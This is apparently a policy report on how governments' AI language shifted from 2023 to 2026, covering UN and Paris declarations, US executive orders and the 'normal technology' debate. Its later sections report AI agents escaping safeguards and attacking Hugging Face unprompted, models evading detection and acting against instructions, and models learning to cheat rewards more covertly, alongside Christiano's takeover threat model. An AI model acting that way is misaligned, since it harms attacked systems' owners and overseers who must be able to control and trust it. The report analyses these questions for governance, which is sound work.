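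- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

The Assembly limited both to non-military uses. It gave the Dialogue a broad agenda that covers human rights, open-source software, and gaps in skills and computing power as well as safety. This agenda fits the public-interest frame and the interests of most members, which have no frontier developer. The Dialogue also lets them take part, which the early safety summits did not. Fewer than thirty countries signed the declaration at Bletchley.

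The summer's break-ins pushed frontier risk up the UN's agenda. In September 2026 the scientific panel concluded that the attack on Hugging Face gave no assurance that people can reliably keep such systems under control, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Days later, on 23 September, France held a meeting on AI and international security as that month's president of the Security Council.

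Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats, and asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reported warnings that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control.

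Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had the most direct experience of the problem and came to a different conclusion. He argued that the biggest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong states and weak ones. He had a commercial interest in this argument because his company distributes open models. But it also made the UN's old concern about access a security concern, since a hospital in a poor country cannot repair its systems quickly if only attackers have the best tools.

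The governments disagreed about who should act. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and asked for an international framework. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protection to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Michael Kratsios said that fast progress was no reason to pause, and opposed a global regulator. Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that Russia's delegate also wanted human control over AI, but thought each state should decide what that means. China gave equal weight to development and security, as it usually does.

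The meeting is better evidence of concern than of agreement, because the country chairing the Council chooses the theme and a briefing isn't binding. The Council had already held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain as chair. It can pass binding resolutions, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto them, and of those three only China sounded open to stronger international rules.

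### A smaller group in Paris

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron's government tried again with fewer participants. Nine governments and nine companies signed a text that France published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) and the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Unlike the Paris statement of February 2025, it covers frontier models, and the signatories name "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

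The companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also promised to be able to shut their models down "including during training and internal use", stages that the European, Chinese and American rules mostly do not cover. All the signatories recognised the value of sharing information on "AI control incidents", a category that barely existed in official language two years earlier. These commitments, like the earlier declarations, are unenforceable.

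Japan, Canada and Norway signed, as did Britain, which had refused to sign the text of February 2025. *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler 2026) reported that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed, but the Dutch government's list of signatories includes Japan and is better evidence. The EU itself, South Korea, China and the United States are not on the list. The EU's absence probably means little, because three of its members are listed and it already imposes stricter duties than the text contains. The absence of the United States is more significant, because several of the companies that signed are American.

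The table shows each body's main frame at the start and end of the period. The 2023 labels are less precise because the EU and Japan each used several frames then.

| Body | Main frame in 2023 | Main frame in late 2026 | One instrument, and how it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Public-interest, with some frontier-risk | Innovation | Power to fine developers of general-purpose models, which contradicts it |
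| Japan | Frontier-risk, through voluntary rules | Innovation and security | Draft duty to prevent cyberattacks, with penalties, which fits the security frame |
| South Korea | Innovation | Innovation | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations, which contradict it, though the grace period fits |
| United Nations | Public-interest | Public-interest, with more frontier-risk | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which fits its concern with access |

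## Why did the language change, and was the change justified?

Most of the governments in this report changed how they spoke about AI at least once between 2023 and 2026, and the US government did so twice. Observers usually offer one of five explanations, and each predicts something about when and where the language changed.

| Explanation | When the language should move | Where it should move |
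|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Soon after a new leader takes office | Only in countries that changed leaders |
| Rivalry with China | After Chinese advances | Mostly in the United States and among its allies |
| Industry pressure | After companies lobby | Where the big developers have most influence |
| The summit host's interests | From one summit to the next | In summit texts more than in domestic policy |
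| Evidence about models | After new models or incidents | In many countries at about the same time |

A change in language that coincides with an event shows only a correlation. A draft revised after somebody asked for the change, or an official's explanation of the decision, would be better evidence of the cause.

### New leaders

The election plainly caused the American shift in January 2025. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Joe Biden's AI order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Donald Trump revoked it six months later, on his first day in office.

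The explanation works badly outside the United States. The Seoul summit's agenda had widened eight months before Trump returned to office. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the warning about extinction in 2023 and was still leading the European Commission when it dropped its liability proposal in 2025. In Britain, Labour took office in July 2024 promising binding rules for frontier developers, so the change of party should have made the government's language sterner. Instead, the government removed the word "safety" from the institute's name seven months later, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The American election may well have influenced that decision, but no British minister has said so.

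US policy then changed again under the same president. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a divided administration. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of new rules. Policy can change without an election when one of these groups gains influence. By October the Commerce Department was managing voluntary reviews that had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's unnamed sources.

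Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the main point, that "we need to win". If he is right, the goal had stayed the same since 2025, and officials had changed their minds only about what winning required.

### China and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model in mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained its base model for a small fraction of what American firms spent. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry.

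R1 came too late to have caused the American turn. Trump revoked Biden's AI order the day R1 was released, and he signed his own order on AI dominance four days before Nvidia's shares fell. But R1 gave him a good example. Until then, supporters of regulation could say that American companies were far enough ahead to tolerate some delay, and R1 made this much harder to argue. Three weeks after the release, JD Vance warned in Paris against cheap technology from authoritarian states. He may have had DeepSeek in mind, though no official is known to have said that R1 changed the speech. R1's effect on policy instruments is easier to see, since CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models that September.

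But rivalry with China can support cautious language too, because anyone can download a capable Chinese model that CAISI found easy to hijack. In May 2026, both sides of the dispute over Trump's draft order cited China. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead. Some White House security officials warned that without a review, China and other adversaries could turn the new models against the United States (張, 2026, *矽谷大老遊說 AI新行政命令 川普剎車*).

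The rivalry between the United States and China also predates the change in language it is supposed to explain. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, a year before both countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

### Lobbying

Officials reportedly wrote the May draft over several weeks with a lot of help from the industry. Sacks at first indicated that he could accept it, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He then reportedly told Trump that companies would feel obliged to seek clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could delay even small updates, and that a later president might abuse the system. Officials replied that the draft covered only frontier models and would not bind a later president, according to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*.

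Accounts differ on who besides Sacks persuaded Trump. Elon Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same about Mark Zuckerberg, The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reported. According to The Washington Post, as relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, Trump decided after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders. In that account, he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg that afternoon, then told his staff that the order could not go ahead. The evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is therefore strong, but it is weaker for Musk and Zuckerberg than most headlines suggested.

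Twelve days later Trump signed nearly the same text, but with government access cut to 30 days. Some companies had asked for 14 days, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft. So the lobbying delayed the order and probably shortened the review.

The industry's influence went further in September. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched the White House Accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it. If the reports are right, the head of a company the Accord covers wrote the administration's main response to the summer's break-ins. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) adds that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang had each called the White House earlier that month, and that a proposed federal oversight body then disappeared. This evidence is weaker because it is mainly the order of events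 as told on a finance website.

Industry pressure explains the differences between places reasonably well, since the EU and Japan have few frontier developers of their own and went further towards penalties than the United States did. But companies wanted different things, so industry pressure explains a decision only when we know which company asked for what. In 2023 company leaders' warnings helped Sunak to justify his speech about catastrophe. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

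The usual explanations for the change omit voters. Enikos reports that the White House faced growing discontent among Trump's supporters, who worried about their jobs and electricity bills. The June order addresses neither concern, so the discontent may have made officials more willing to act without influencing what they did.

### Hosts

The summit texts closely matched their hosts' interests. South Korea got a passage on low-power chips, France promoted investment and nuclear electricity, and India asked for affordable computing. Those interests don't explain what governments did at home, such as Britain renaming its AI institute or Europe delaying its rules for high-risk AI.

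France is a useful test because it hosted twice under the same president. Emmanuel Macron's diplomats left loss of control out of the statement of February 2025, and his government put it into the declaration of November 2026. France still wanted investment, and its leading AI company, Mistral, signed. This is partly because nine governments can agree on sharper language than sixty can. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere also happened between the two.

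### Evidence about models

Risk language faded in 2025 even though evidence of danger was growing, so the evidence can't explain the change. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and AI models were steadily improving on the British institute's self-replication tests.

Governments may have changed their language because two years had passed since the warnings of 2023 without a catastrophe. An official could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the risk for that reason, but Vance did not argue this in Paris. He talked about opportunity, incumbents and foreign regulators. Howard Lutnick came closest to making the argument a few months later, when he told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks.

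The timing fits much better in 2026. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, Trump signed his order in June, and Japan rewrote its plan in July. The UN panel's warning, the White House Accord, Japan's proposal for penalties and the new Paris declaration followed the summer's break-ins, all within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face. These governments have different leaders, industries and relations with China. The Straits Times reported that Mythos triggered the American order. Even Sacks, who opposed the order, called the concerns about the model legitimate, which is better evidence than the timing.

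However, the evidence did not determine which words governments used. Faced with the same incidents, governments in Paris wrote about loss of control, while Trump ordered his agencies to say "super intelligence". According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), he still does not share the fear that AI could escape control.

### AI as normal technology

None of these causes shows whether governments were right to stop talking about catastrophe. A government could have reached a sound view because of lobbying, or a mistaken one after studying the evidence.

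*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, makes the fullest argument that the fear was misplaced. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, wrote it with his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he does not consider himself an AI sceptic and that existential threats are among the "valid things to worry about".

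"AI as Normal Technology" begins with how quickly AI can affect the economy. A new capability has no economic effect until somebody builds a product around it, people adopt the product, and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

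AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One American company sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions were of diagnoses that doctors had already made. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators add checks.

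Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to keep AI under control, because a system has to do well at less important decisions before a company lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and therefore ignores traffic laws. Its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They treat deception by a model as an engineering problem that developers can test for.

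Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might turn out to be zero and that research can help to show whether it is. They see the uncertainty as similar to that about an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more observations settled the question. Until it's known whether the risk from misaligned AI is zero, Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone's percentage, because there is no set of similar past events to calculate it from.

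### Resilience and nonproliferation

They therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open models. Resilience means making society better at absorbing harm, for instance by repairing software faster and checking who orders synthetic DNA. Their reasons are that the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread, and that a defence that depends on restricting a few companies fails completely once a model leaks.

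They admit that the two policies can conflict. Open models help defenders and prevent a few firms from controlling the technology, but releasing them would be a terrible idea if a model might become an uncontrollable superintelligence. A government that doesn't know which future it faces can't fully prepare for both. They therefore recommend starting with measures that help either way, such as reporting of harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, transparency from developers and more technical expertise in government.

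Little of this supports what Washington did in 2025. By their standard, dropping the language of catastrophe could count as a correction, but ending the duty to report safety tests would not. They call regulation versus innovation a false choice. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do, but the Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in the week of the Paris summit. Governments that adopted the innovation frame treated AI as a product while removing some of the tools for governing products.

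*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* was published by the Knight institute in May 2026, shortly before Trump's order. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of expected harm, burdens those who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. It argues that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

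The Sanders and Casar bill has the first two features but would go through Congress. Trump's order bypassed Congress but let companies decline review. Narayanan and Kapoor had heard only rumours of the order when they placed it "relatively low" on their scale. They thought such reviews could give defenders more time if done well. They also considered export controls on chips a modest measure, but doubted that any restriction could keep a dangerous capability scarce for more than a few months. This is roughly consistent with the British institute's figure of four to seven months for open models to catch up in cyber skills.

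They wanted the government to use those months to help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own weaknesses. They cited encryption as a warning against restriction. American officials once limited its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. The officials later gave up, and encryption now protects online banking. It is a fair precedent for the harm panic can do, but the comparison is limited because encryption programs don't break into other systems.

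A more serious difficulty, which proponents of resilience raise themselves, is that it depends on many agencies spending money and working together for years, which they think the American government does badly. If Congress won't pay for hospitals' defences, the realistic alternative to restricting a model may be to do nothing.

### The case that governments lost time

Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, agrees that AI is a normal technology for the labour market but disagrees about risk, because new models acquire abilities that even their developers didn't expect. Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, who don't need a company's permission to start using a model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this, so they rely on resilience to stop criminals.

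Other critics are more worried about the models. In May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in the journal *Science* that existing governance efforts barely addressed autonomous systems. So governments were unprepared even when they talked most about catastrophe. The change of language can't have caused the whole problem, but it may have deprived them of the time to fix it. Ministers never produced the thresholds they had hoped to propose by the Paris summit, Commerce never finished its reporting rule, and Britain never introduced its bill. When Bengio addressed the Security Council in September 2026, he was still asking for a common definition of an AI incident.

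Paul Christiano helped invent the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, and ran safety work at the American government's AI centre from 2024 to 2026, under Biden and Trump. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. He puts the chance at about 50% if companies were to build AI as fast and as easily as they could, but hopes the real chance is much lower because he expects some precautions.

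He argues that because developers reward models for high scores, some models learn to get them by cheating. When developers penalise the cheating they catch, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He also expects AI to speed up AI research within a year or two, which would leave much less time to find a remedy. He thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters.

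Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody has a model or a set of past cases from which to calculate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that risk estimates are a poor basis for policy, while Christiano concludes that the danger is great enough to act on anyway, much as Sunak argued in 2023. The lack of data alone doesn't support either conclusion. Whether a precaution is justified also depends on how burdensome it is and whether a government could undo it later, which makes a duty to report incidents easy to defend and a long halt to training hard to defend.

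Calls to slow down also meet a political objection. The technology newsletter Stratechery, in *Technology and Society*, called Dario Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". A slowdown would indeed give somebody the power to decide who may train which models, but this drawback of the policy is not evidence about the size of the risk.

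### Workers and people subject to automated decisions

A third group thinks this dispute is about the wrong people. When the open letter called for a pause in March 2023, the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the harms of AI are real and present, and come from the acts of people and companies. They pointed to exploited workers, creators whose work companies take without paying, and people whom automated systems misjudge.

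The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what they meant. The tax authority used an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and officials wrongly ordered thousands of families to repay benefits. The government resigned over it in January 2021.

Frontier-model tests would not have found that problem. Narayanan and Kapoor surveyed about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. Thresholds based on training compute or cyber skills will not cover such a program, however much damage the program does.

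Narayanan and Kapoor are close to the third group on this subject. In *At a glance*, they say their earlier newsletter was about harmful applications "deployed here and now". In the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that if AI is normal, discrimination, job losses, inequality and surveillance become "far more important" than catastrophic risks.

Critics before Bletchley had complained that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms. But when that talk faded, present harms mostly received less attention in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's principles on labour and civil rights along with the reporting duty, Britain's institute stopped working on bias, and the Commission proposed to delay its rules on hiring and credit. The Paris statement was an exception because it addressed jobs and access, but it wasn't binding. The wish for growth was evidently a bigger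 obstacle to protecting workers and applicants than talk of catastrophe had been.

This weakens the complaint against people who worry about frontier risk, but not the rest of the third position. Officials can examine a hiring program today, find out whom it rejects, and compensate them, which is more practical than most proposals about superintelligence.

### What the agent incidents show

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident supports two readings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company wrote that its models were working "under reduced safeguards" and that they took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

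Security specialists emphasise the safeguards. Joshua Saxe, who led work on AI security at Meta, said in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry could have predicted the attack and had not taken basic measures. He said OpenAI had already caught its models escaping twice and thought it had fixed the problem, and that Anthropic, Meta, a testing company and the British institute had all had similar incidents within about a year. If a government's own testers had one too, carelessness at OpenAI is only part of the explanation.

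Those who see AI as an agent emphasise what the models did. Nate Soares, who runs a non-profit concerned with extinction from AI, said in DT Next's *Loss of control* that they had committed crimes "on their own initiative". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face called the incident the "first autonomous agent cyber attack" in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). Christiano thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences, he says, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those differences are very large, and the argument is about whether they will disappear in later models.

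Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2026 with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They call the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Control, unlike alignment, works from outside the model, for instance by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They would spend any additional money on control, and they want standards for how AI companies organise their safety work.

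The Accord's auditors and board committees are a step in that direction. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe such audits also have serious consequences under securities law. That seems plausible for a company that misleads its investors, but those consequences would protect shareholders more directly than the owner of a hacked server.

They also admit mistakes. In 2025 they wrote that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, not development. They now say they paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies develop and evaluate models, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI's hacking skills could improve. The first admission matters most for governments, because Chinese and European rules depend largely on whether a model is released to the public.

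But they think the incidents support one of their main predictions. The agents misbehaved while they were still far from causing serious harm, and they were bad at hiding it. If warnings come this early, companies and governments have time to react. However, if penalties teach some models to cheat less visibly, as Christiano's account of training suggests, early warnings may stop just as the models become more dangerous.

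Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so the incident supports the agent view. It doesn't show that people can't regain control, since OpenAI did. The ministers in Seoul had worried about models that evade oversight, and on this narrow point they described the danger of 2026 better than the later texts from Paris and New Delhi.

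The next few years should help decide between the two readings. If companies install proper controls and break-ins become rarer while models improve, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right. Christiano will look right if agents keep getting past good controls, or if investigators discover the break-ins only months later. Outsiders can tell which is happening only if companies have to report what their agents do. Such a requirement fits both sides' proposals, but no government has yet imposed it on all internal testing.
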